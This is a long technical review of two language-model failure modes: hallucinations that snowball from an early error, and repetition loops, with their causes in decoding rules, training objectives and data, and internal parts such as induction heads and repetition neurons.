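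*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared adjacent claims in long factual prose answers by Qwen3 models. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported than if it was supported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because 74% of its claims that followed a supported claim were already unsupported. But the absolute gap also widened, from about 6 percentage points in the smallest model to about 21 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models still made fewer unsupported claims overall. The study used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, to reduce differences between topics. Even so, two neighbouring claims may both be wrong because the model has learned little about that part of the topic, and not because one error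 caused the other.

### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, argued that models make some false claims only because of an earlier error. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the false factorization 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and when asked separately, GPT-4 answered correctly that 13 is not a factor of it.

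Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. They chose questions they expected a transformer could not answer in a single step. GPT-4 and the ChatGPT model of the time still began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. When they took the false claims from the models' explanations and asked about them in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so the rejected claims, at least, did not come from missing knowledge.

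Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on the senator questions and most of the others. This supports the idea that answering too early was the problem, although step-by-step reasoning also gave the models more computation, which helps with primes and flights in any case. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing, because a false step in the reasoning could lead to further errors just as a false first word could. Raising the temperature made little difference.

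The experiment shows that models support wrong answers with claims they would otherwise reject. Zhang and colleagues never replaced the first answer while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, so the experiment does not show how many later errors would disappear if the first one were corrected.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues did this in the second of their two studies. They gave 200 questions from SimpleQA to each of three models: GPT-OSS-120B, ALLaM-2-7B and the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B. Of the 600 responses, 128 stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim that built on it. Removing 17 that hedged or refused left 111, of which 72 came from ALLaM.

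One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had supposedly demonstrated the lamp. The experimenters cut the answer off after the name, replaced the name with the correct one, Ichisuke Fujioka, and had the model continue. In a control condition, they inserted a different wrong name, Shoichi Tanaka. They also asked each question again on its own. Two annotators, who did not know which condition a response came from, counted the later claims that the reference contradicted or did not support.

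Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of such errors from 1.70 to 0.75. The continuations were about as long as before, so the drop was not due to shorter text. None of the original answers included a self-correction.

The different wrong fact worked just as well as the correct one, so the result above is not enough to confirm the snowballing account. Among the 97 items where the model refused neither continuation, 54.6% had no later error after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.38$). Only Qwen seemed to do better with the correct fact, with errors in 3 of 14 continuations against 7 of 14 with the wrong one, but these are too few to rely on. When asked the question on its own, the models answered correctly in 2 of 111 cases.

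For these questions, the controls rule out the version of snowballing in which a model knows the truth but its first error keeps it from saying so. The first fact seems to influence what follows, but whether it was correct made no detectable difference. Sadi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Replacing the original wrong fact with any other, true or false, may break a chain of details that it had supported. Or the later claims may have been separate fabrications that the models happened to produce less often after a different first fact.

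The second explanation deserves weight because the 111 answers were chosen so that all of them already contained a wrong fact and further claims built on it. Almost any fresh continuation was therefore likely to contain fewer errors. Sampling new continuations after the original wrong fact would have been a useful extra control. If errors had fallen by half there too, the replacement would have had no effect of its own.

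The results also conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they seem to. SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, and if a model never learned who built the arc lamp, a correction can't help it recall the answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model would reject its later, supporting claims, while Sadi and colleagues tested whether it could supply the original answer. GPT-OSS might well have rejected the invented employer if asked about him separately, but the experiment didn't test this. Sadi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with questions that each model answers correctly on its own. If snowballing suppresses known facts, the correct replacement should then do better than the wrong one.

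## Why does generated text fall into repetition?

Earlier output can also spoil what follows even when none of it is false, as when a model writes the same phrase over and over. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known description of the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, where "degeneration" means output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a text as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

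| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from unaltered probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Human authors | 12.38 | 0.28% |

Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. Top-k sampling draws from the k most likely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

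Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability that the model gave each token. That probability was about 67% under greedy decoding but only 8% in human text. The model gives the loops a much higher probability than human text, so they don't come from a failure to find the most probable text. Human text moves between predictable and surprising words. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is intrinsic to language, since people avoid stating the obvious. Searching harder for probable text makes the text worse, a problem some researchers call the likelihood trap.

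Even a perfect model can produce repetitive text if decoding picks the most probable output. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable run of 20 tosses is 20 heads, although it comes up only about once in 27,000 tries. Greedy decoding from a perfect model of the coin would write "heads" forever.

### How the likeliest word leads back to itself

The simplest language model in which this happens is a Markov chain, which chooses each word from the previous word alone. Here is part of an invented one:

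| Previous word | Likeliest next word | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| the | army (0.4) | navy (0.3), war (0.3) |
| army | and (0.5) | was (0.3), marched (0.2) |
| and | the (0.6) | its (0.4) |

Greedy decoding repeats "the army and" endlessly. Sampling completes this loop once with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, and three times in a row with probability below 0.2%. Because the vocabulary is finite, greedy decoding in such a chain must either loop or reach the token that ends the text.

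A large language model receives the whole text so far, so it could continue a second "the army and" differently from the first. Usually it repeats the earlier continuation. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. The usual explanation is that parts of the network copy earlier text. If each token in a loop has reached a probability of 0.98, the next 50 tokens of the loop have a joint probability of about 36%, compared with about $2 \times 10^{-55}$ for 50 tokens of human text with a perplexity of 12.38.

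### Blaming the likelihood objective

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argued in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) that the training objective is mainly at fault. The next-token loss rewards giving the actual token a high probability but does not specifically reward ranking it first, and greedy decoding uses only the first-ranked token. They also blamed exposure bias.

As evidence, they gave a transformer real encyclopedia text and checked whether its top-ranked next token had already appeared in the previous 128 words. It had in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the actual next word. The model had not written any of the preceding text, so exposure bias cannot explain the gap. But taking the top-ranked token is one step of greedy decoding, and it favours common words, which are likely to have appeared already. A fairer test of the training objective would add up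 all the probability the model gives to earlier words and compare that total with 49%.

Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - P_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of tokens already in the text, except the correct next token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, an incorrect repeat adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 0.01 if the model gives it probability 0.01. In a sequence-level version, the model generates its own continuations, and training lowers the probability of tokens in any sequence that recurs.

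| Training | Repeated four-token sequences, greedy decoding | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human authors | 0.6% | |

Models with nearly the same perplexity repeated themselves to very different degrees, so the ordinary loss does little to control repetition. This does not show that the loss causes repetition, because a penalty on repeating should reduce repetition whatever its cause.

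### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) instead blamed "the traits of our language itself" in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*. Some words follow many others. A word's inflow is the sum of the probabilities that each possible preceding word leads to it. If "of", "in", "on", "to" and "and" each lead to "the" with probability 0.3, these five alone give "the" an inflow of 1.5. After a high-inflow word, text can return to it through many other words.

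They analysed a Markov chain with a matrix $B$, whose entry $B_{ij}$ is the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. The diagonal of $B^{k}$ gives the probability that each word comes round again after $k$ steps. A loop counts as repetition only when the text goes round it twice, so their measure of average repetition uses $2k$ steps:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

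Here $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries, and $\zeta n$ is the average number of different words that can follow a word. In the army example, greedy decoding gives each word only one successor, so $\zeta n = 1$. The trace is 3 whenever $k$ is a multiple of 3, so the sum grows without limit. Sampling spreads the probability over more successors, which keeps $R$ small.

Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound on $R$ that rises with inflow. A higher bound allows more repetition but does not prove that more occurs, so they tested the idea by merging strongly linked pairs such as "involved in" into single words. In text sampled from a language model, this lowered their measure of repeated sequences from 0.215, for temperature sampling alone, to 0.156. Human raters gave similar repetition scores to merging (3.40), nucleus sampling (3.38) and greedy decoding (3.34), although greedy text was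 by far the most repetitive on the automatic measures.

High-inflow words also tend to be common words, so it is hard to tell which property matters. Vera Zúñiga (2026) separated the two in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. He repeatedly took each model's likeliest next token, given only the last two tokens, and recorded where the sequences ended up. In 12 of the 13 models he could compare, the most common endpoint was in the top tenth of tokens by inflow. But when he compared each endpoint with 50 tokens of similar frequency, its inflow ranked at the 32nd percentile in the median model, below the 50th expected by chance. The sequences therefore seem to end at common words, and high inflow adds nothing to the explanation. This result applies to a two-token window, which is much shorter than the context a model normally has.

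### Repetition in the training text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, proposed that models repeat because their training text does. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a passage that are not new:

$$\text{rep-2} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different two-word sequences}}{\text{number of two-word sequences}}$$

"The army and the army" has four two-word sequences, three of them different, so its repetition score is 25%. Ordinary writing also scores above zero because authors reuse names, technical terms and grammatical phrases.

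Li and colleagues sorted the training passages in each of five datasets (encyclopedia articles, web pages, court opinions, medical papers and scientific preprints) by rep-2. They split each sorted dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each part. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The models amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold. Models trained on equally repetitive text from different datasets could still repeat at different rates.

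Sorting by repetition also changes the kind of text in each group. The most repetitive sixth of an encyclopedia probably has more lists, sports results and military units than the least repetitive sixth. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on complete datasets, using a method they called repetition dropout. During training, they randomly blocked the model's attention to repeated two-word sequences, with a probability of 60%, so that it often had to predict the next word without them. For a control model, they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

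| Training | Encyclopedia | Court opinions | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random tokens blocked | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated sequences blocked | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human authors | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The table gives rep-2 for 128-token greedy continuations. Blocking repeated sequences had a much larger effect than blocking random tokens, so the effect was not due to losing just any context. Blocking repeated sequences also made the models worse at prediction. On encyclopedia text, perplexity rose from 21.98 to 28.26, compared with 23.50 in the random-token control.

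In a further test, Li and colleagues hid earlier occurrences of a word from an ordinary model. The probability it gave the next occurrence dropped noticeably if the word belonged to the topic of the passage, but not if it was a grammatical word or part of a stock phrase. This suggests that the ability to copy, which produces loops, also helps the model predict text. For example, an article about a lobster species will name it again, and a model that copies the name predicts the article better.

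Repetition dropout is strong evidence that learning to use repeated words contributes to loops. It is less direct evidence that repetition in the training data contributes, because it changed only the network's access to repeated words, not the text itself. We would expect the same result if copying inside the network caused the loops.

### Do the rival explanations reduce to this one?

Li and colleagues argue that earlier remedies, whatever theory inspired them, all worked by discouraging models from learning repetition. They tested this with Fu and colleagues' merging of high-inflow pairs and with ScaleGrad, a method from *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) that adjusts training to favour words not yet in the text. They applied each remedy only to repeated words, then only to an equal number of words chosen at random from those it normally targets.

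| Remedy and its target | Share of training words | rep-2 of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47.1% |
| Merging: all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| Merging: repeated high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 43.6% |
| Merging: random high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad: all earlier words | 100% | 12.5% |
| ScaleGrad: repeated earlier words | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| ScaleGrad: random earlier words | 19.0% | 23.0% |

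The merging results fit the argument well, since merging random pairs did not help at all. The ScaleGrad results fit it less well, since penalizing random earlier words lowered rep-2 by 24.1 points, about four fifths of the 29.5-point drop from penalizing repeated words. Most of ScaleGrad's benefit therefore did not depend on choosing words that the training text repeats.

Li and colleagues point out that the models trained with repetition dropout used the ordinary likelihood loss and still repeated little, so that loss does not make heavy repetition unavoidable. They also treat the rising probability of a repeated phrase as a by-product of learning from repetitive text, though others had proposed it as a cause of repetition. In real articles, topic words are usually more probable the second time they appear than the first. Their evidence that repetition dropout stops repetition from reinforcing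 itself comes mainly from sample texts.

They looked for the same pattern in larger models. Llama 2 7B had a rep-2 of 47.8% before fine-tuning and 15.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition (5.5%). Fine-tuning instead on more repetitive encyclopedia text (10.3%) raised it to 54.1%. But Alpaca also differs from an encyclopedia in subject, format and length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition.

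Li and colleagues write that architecture and size may also contribute, but that these factors "have not been quantitatively evaluated". They began to test size using Meta's OPT models. Repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated heavily. They did not vary the architecture, since every model they trained from scratch was a GPT-2. Vera Zúñiga's later comparison of model families trained on the same corpus suggests that corpus and size do not fully determine how much a model repeats.

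### Entering a loop and staying in it

None of these explanations says much about why a model that has started to repeat itself doesn't stop. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, treat entering a loop and staying in it as separate risks:

$$P(\text{text dominated by a loop}) \le R_T \cdot \bar{\rho}^{\,\ell}$$

Here $R_T$ is the probability of entering a loop within $T$ tokens, $\bar\rho$ is the highest probability of staying in it for one more step, and $\ell$ is the number of steps the loop must last to dominate the text. Because $\bar\rho$ is raised to a power, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the second factor from about 12% to about 1% over 20 steps.

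They also tested how easily a loop can be avoided at its start. They found the point where repetition began, replaced two tokens there with likely alternatives, and let a Llama model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. The greedy result is more informative because greedy decoding would have produced the same text again without the replacement, whereas a fresh sample might have avoided the loop anyway.

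Once a loop has begun, some sampling rules can make it impossible for the model to leave it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that the probability of a loop repeating again is the product of the probabilities of its tokens under the sampling rule. Suppose a ten-token sentence has repeated until each token has a probability of 0.92. Sampling directly from these probabilities produces another copy with probability $0.92^{10}$, or about 43%, so the loop will probably end soon. But nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least 0.9. At every step, that set contains only the token that continues the loop, so the loop is certain to continue.

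Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) justified nucleus sampling in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has some chance of occurring in real text. But once the text is in a loop, only the discarded tokens could end the repetition. Fu and colleagues had already warned that, at a fixed temperature, discarding unlikely tokens could make repetition worse.

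Chen and Wang measured this in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, repeating sentences and other short texts up to 200 times. With nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$, 71–100% of the texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions measured, depending on the model. With unaltered probabilities, none were. A loop can also last without being locked. At a temperature of 0.6 with no tokens discarded, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the length limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and lists. With its recommended settings, which discard tokens, it did so in 59.

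### Which penalties break a loop

Many programs that run language models offer repetition penalties, which subtract an amount $d$ from the scores of tokens already used. Chen and Wang show that a fixed penalty only raises the probability at which a loop locks. With $p = 0.9$, penalties of 1, 2 and 3 raise it from 0.9 to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945, so a loop whose tokens have reached a probability of 0.999 stays locked under all three. A penalty that grows with each use of a token eventually unlocks the loop, provided unused tokens keep some minimum probability. In the tests, a penalty that counted uses over the whole text left no loop locked at the end, while one that counted uses in only the last 64 tokens left most loops locked in ten of the eleven models.

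Growing penalties also suppress necessary repetition. With a mild version of the whole-text penalty, Llama 3.1 8B produced 43% of the requested list items, compared with 66% under its default settings.

DRY, a popular alternative, penalizes only tokens that would extend a word-for-word match with earlier text, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. Matches stop at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to protect formatting, so in a loop of short records such as "name: Ann", no match grows long enough for a large penalty. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon after every few tokens of otherwise ordinary sentences. With a gap of six tokens between colons, 61% of locked loops stayed locked under DRY, compared with only 0.2% with a gap of eight.

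Adding a term that grows each time the same continuation occurs, whatever the punctuation, closed the gap. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 with DRY to zero. But DRY itself lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations keep reusing the same expressions. It also reduced two of the models' success at repeating something word for word on request from above 90% to about 10%. Replacing DRY's length rule with the new term restored the mathematics scores, and only one of the 1,800 outputs looped to the limit.

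### Does a cure by decoding show that decoding was the cause?

Decoding clearly contributes to loops, but Welleck and colleagues object that sampling does not correct the model's poor probabilities, and *Straight to the Gradient* repeats the objection. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities can help show whether they cause loops. When GPT-2 was sampled this way, 0.22% of its texts looped, a slightly lower rate than in human writing. For that model, the loops seem to come mostly from decoding rules that favour likely tokens. However, the comparison may make the model look better than it is, because much of the sampled text was incoherent, and incoherent text is unlikely to settle into a pattern.

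In Chen and Wang's tests, however, a newer model, Qwen3-4B, looped until it reached the length limit in 24 of 360 structured outputs, even at a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded. Llama 3.1 8B never did. This setting samples from the model's own probabilities, so Qwen3-4B's probabilities must themselves favour loops.

Changing the network also changes the rate of repetition, even when the decoding rule stays the same. Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model, removing parts of it to make it smaller, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Under greedy decoding, looping rose from 26.6% to about 63%, even though Alpaca, a dataset with little repetition, had reduced repetition in Li and colleagues' experiment.

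Training can reduce loops in practical systems too. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained document-transcription models to prefer good transcriptions of scanned documents to looping ones, which cut the looping rate by up to 87.6%. They conclude that degeneration is not solely a decoding failure. But reducing loops through training or decoding doesn't by itself show what caused them, because either method can counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else.

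It is similarly unclear how much of the tenfold amplification that Li and colleagues reported comes from the decoding method and how much from the models, because they measured it only under greedy decoding. Sampling from their models with unaltered probabilities would help separate the two. If the output then repeated about as much as the training text, greedy decoding would account for most of the amplification. If it still repeated far more, the models would have learned to repeat more than their data did.

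## What inside the network keeps a repetition going?

Holtzman and colleagues found that each copy of a phrase tends to raise the probability of the next. Without this self-reinforcement, a loop would usually end within a few rounds. Jin Xu and colleagues studied the effect in more detail in 2022, and researchers have since looked for the parts of the network that produce it. They have mostly examined attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer, and neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward steps.

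### Each copy raises the odds of the next

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. Under greedy decoding, the model ended up repeating a phrase in 82% of cases. The probability it assigned to the phrase's tokens rose over the phrase's first ten occurrences. This probability also rose when they removed the original text and supplied only two copies of the phrase, though it started much lower.

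*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* describes a similar effect for pairs of tokens. The more often two tokens have appeared together in the context, the more strongly the model predicts one from the other. The paper traces this to likelihood training on text with the same property. The effect helps a model predict human writing, but it applies equally to text the model wrote.

### How an induction head copies

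When a text contains the tokens A B and later reaches A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it, so B's position contains the information that A came before it. When A returns, the induction head matches it against this information, attends to B's position and copies B forward. The two heads don't rely on a learned association between A and B, so they can also continue repeated random strings.

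If the model now writes B, the text contains A B twice, and the next A has two matches. Attention divides a fixed total among all positions, so more matches can together take a larger share. Suppose each match has a weight of 20 and all the other positions together have a weight of 100. One match then gets 17% of the attention, three together get 38% and ten together get 67%, even though the weight of each match is still 20.

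Real induction heads differ in how they spread attention over repeated text. Saanum (2025) repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and examined the induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended about equally to the copies, as in the example, while another attended more to the most recent one.

Attention to recent copies can also make a loop stable. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran models for up to 2,500 tokens on prompts designed to cause loops. The variety of the output stayed high at first, then dropped sharply and did not recover. Smaller models collapsed sooner and more often. After the collapse, some heads attended mainly to a short stretch of recent text.

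In many current models, position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens. If the text repeats every 20 tokens, each token follows nearly the same tokens, at the same distances, as the token 20 places earlier did. The attention pattern therefore repeats too, and nothing in it makes the model stop repeating.

*LoopGuard* breaks loops by deleting the repeated stretch from the model's cache, which stores what attention needs from earlier tokens. It keeps the opening instructions, a thin sample of older text and a little of the recent text. The method reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points without changing the model's parameters. Some memory-saving methods do the reverse, because they keep the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are the repeated ones.

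### Do copying heads drown out the rest?

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, made the strongest claim for induction heads. They proposed that in a loop these heads contribute so much to the token scores that other heads hardly matter. Their measure is roughly

$$\tau = \frac{\lVert \ell_{\text{ind}} \rVert}{\lVert \ell_{\text{ind}} \rVert + \lVert \ell_{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

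where $\ell_{\text{ind}}$ is the induction heads' contribution to the scores and $\ell_{\text{other}}$ is that of the other heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, $\tau$ rose sharply during a repetition test and stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions. To weaken the heads, they divided the heads' output at step $t$ by $\log(t+2)$. By their formula, this would lower a share of 65% to about 23% by the 512th token.

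But the evidence is weak. The repetition test had a target of 512 repetitions, and one would expect copying heads to dominate a task that consists of copying. Wang and colleagues also write that the modified model accurately followed repetition counts up to 512, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 118.9 that their table gives for that target. Shuxun Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, commenting that it needed to be refined. The idea is still a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it has to come from other experiments.

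### Neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked at the feed-forward steps instead. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. Only a few neurons showed a large increase, and the strongest ones kept becoming more active as the repetition continued. The largest group of these neurons was in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle layers.

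Repetition could activate a neuron that does nothing to prolong it, so Hiraoka and Inui tested the neurons by intervening on them. Setting their activity to zero at the start of a repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, which was more than the reduction with randomly chosen neurons. Raising the neurons' activity in ordinary text caused loops. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from earlier text rather than simply favouring words that are easy to repeat.

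Raising the activity of random neurons also caused many loops, which Hiraoka and Inui attribute to unstable internal states. Disturbing a network may therefore make it repeat itself even if the disturbance has nothing to do with copying.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports similar results for features, the patterns of activity that respond to recognizable concepts. Strengthening "repetition features" made GPT-2 small much more repetitive, but had less effect on the larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

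### What happens when each part is removed

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) compared repetition neurons with induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off each kind of component at the start of a repetition in 100 greedy outputs. They also tested whether the model could still learn from examples in its prompt, by giving it ten labelled examples and then asking it to classify strings such as XHXH, which has a pattern, and ZEWF, which has none.

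| Part switched off | Effect on repetitive outputs | Change in share of patterned items recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition neurons, early layers | Negligible | −2 to +1 points |
| Repetition neurons, middle layers | Fewer | −7 to −2 points |
| Repetition neurons, last layers | Down by up to 40% | −68 to −38 points |
| Top 3% of induction heads | Sharp drop | −77 to −53 points |

The last column covers five tasks, with 250 neurons switched off in each neuron condition. The parts that sustain loops are largely the ones the model uses to recognize patterns in its prompt, so removing them to stop repetition also substantially harms performance. The middle-layer neurons are a partial exception, since switching them off lowered scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by less than one point. Switching off those in the last layers lowered scores by about 4 to 12 points.

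The results for attention heads are less clear. Removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, and removing more than the top 3% of induction heads brought some of it back. Induction heads therefore help sustain loops, but a model can still loop without many of them.

When Doan and colleagues removed both the top induction heads and the last-layer neurons, recognition of patterned items fell by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. They infer a cascade in which the heads detect a repetition and then activate the neurons. But the heads and neurons could produce the same result by working in parallel. If the neurons only passed on what the heads detected, disabling them would have no further effect once all the heads were disabled. A better test would switch off the heads and measure whether the neurons still become more active during a repetition. Hiraoka and Inui's earlier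 comparison gives the cascade mixed support, since the heads and neurons were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B but their layers matched poorly in Pythia and Llama.

### The same loop from different heads

Mahaut and Franzon compared two ways of getting a model to repeat the same phrase. In the natural condition, the context contained the human-written opening and the model's own continuation up to the start of the loop. In the copying condition, it contained only two copies of the phrase. The researchers then estimated how much each attention head favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it.

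Two attention heads in Pythia-1.4B were active in both conditions. In the natural condition, they reached full strength only around the second round, when the context contained two copies to match. This timing is what the induction account predicts, and it suggests that a loop can start in some other way and then activate the copying circuit.

Other heads behaved differently in the two conditions. One head in layer 8 strongly supported the loop after natural text but opposed it in the copying condition, while a head in layer 10 was active almost only in the copying condition. Most heads gave the loop some support after natural text, but in the copying condition most had little effect and a growing number opposed the repetition. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, relied on the same two heads in both conditions.

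Mahaut and Franzon suggest that natural loops may be a fallback. Maor Ivgi and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that models repeat themselves when they are uncertain what to write, and that smaller models do so more often. In their revised paper, Mahaut and Franzon report that natural repetition appears early in training, without a well-defined circuit, while the heads used for deliberate copying specialize gradually. During natural repetition, attention goes disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, gives newlines as an example of such tokens.

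The evidence for two mechanisms is suggestive, but the two conditions differed from the start. The researchers chose the natural prompts because they led to loops, so the repeated phrase was already a likely continuation. This may explain some of the model's high confidence in the first round. That confidence is also hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition is a fallback for uncertainty, unless the model is uncertain before the phrase begins. The head measurements only estimate which outputs each head makes more likely, so they do not show which loops would stop without that head. Switching off the layer 8 and layer 10 heads in both conditions would be a more direct test.

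### One token repeated without end

Despite self-reinforcement, a model asked to repeat one word indefinitely may do so for a while and then produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to put much of their attention on the first token of a text. Researchers think the sink helps models write fluently by absorbing attention that a head does not need for other tokens.

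In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token. A neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by adding very large values to that token's representation, which then attracts attention in subsequent layers. The mark can go wrong because of the way attention averages information. At each position, a head computes

$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where $v_i$ is the information taken from token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its share of attention. In the first layer, $v_i$ depends on the token but not on its position. If every token is "poem", every $v_i$ is the same vector $v$, and the average is $v$ however the head divides its attention. A short instruction before the repeated word changes this at first. But with five words of instruction, 500 repetitions and equal attention to each, the instruction gets only about 1%. The first layer's output for the last "poem"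 is then almost the same as for a lone "poem" at the start of a text.

The model therefore marks the repeated tokens as first tokens, and they too attract abnormally high attention. When Yona and colleagues disabled the neurons responsible in Llama 2, the large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. The researchers also caused the failure with similar but not identical tokens, and they report that a targeted patch corrects it without harming the model's general performance.

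Unlike an induction head, which prolongs a repetition, this failure ends one. The averaging argument doesn't apply directly to a loop of several words, because their $v_i$ differ and the average no longer matches any single token's $v_i$. That may be why a model can repeat a whole sentence up to its length limit but fail to keep repeating a single word.

### What builds the copying circuit

Training has to produce induction heads before they can sustain a loop, and the training text affects whether it does. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small two-layer GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text. They measured how strongly the best head attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The heads appeared abruptly, after a number of training tokens that they could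 predict from

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of passages in each training update and $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference.

The strength of the heads depended on repetition. No induction heads formed with passages of 16 tokens or fewer, which seldom contain the same pair of words twice. The researchers then kept the length fixed and varied the share of passages containing a repeated pair. Models trained on more of these passages developed stronger copying heads, but did not develop them earlier, and at a share of 30% the heads did not form. Choosing passages by repetition also changes their subject matter, but experiments with artificial text supported the same conclusion. In those experiments, whether the heads formed depended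 on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the second token followed the first.

Repetition across the corpus can have the opposite effect. In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that training on the same text many times damages induction heads and pushes a model towards memorization. Looking back at the first occurrence of a pair of words helps a model predict the second occurrence in the same passage, but the model has less need to look back when the whole passage recurs during training and it can predict the text from memory. Removing duplicate documents from a corpus might therefore leave these heads intact or even strengthen them, so it is not an obvious way to prevent loops.

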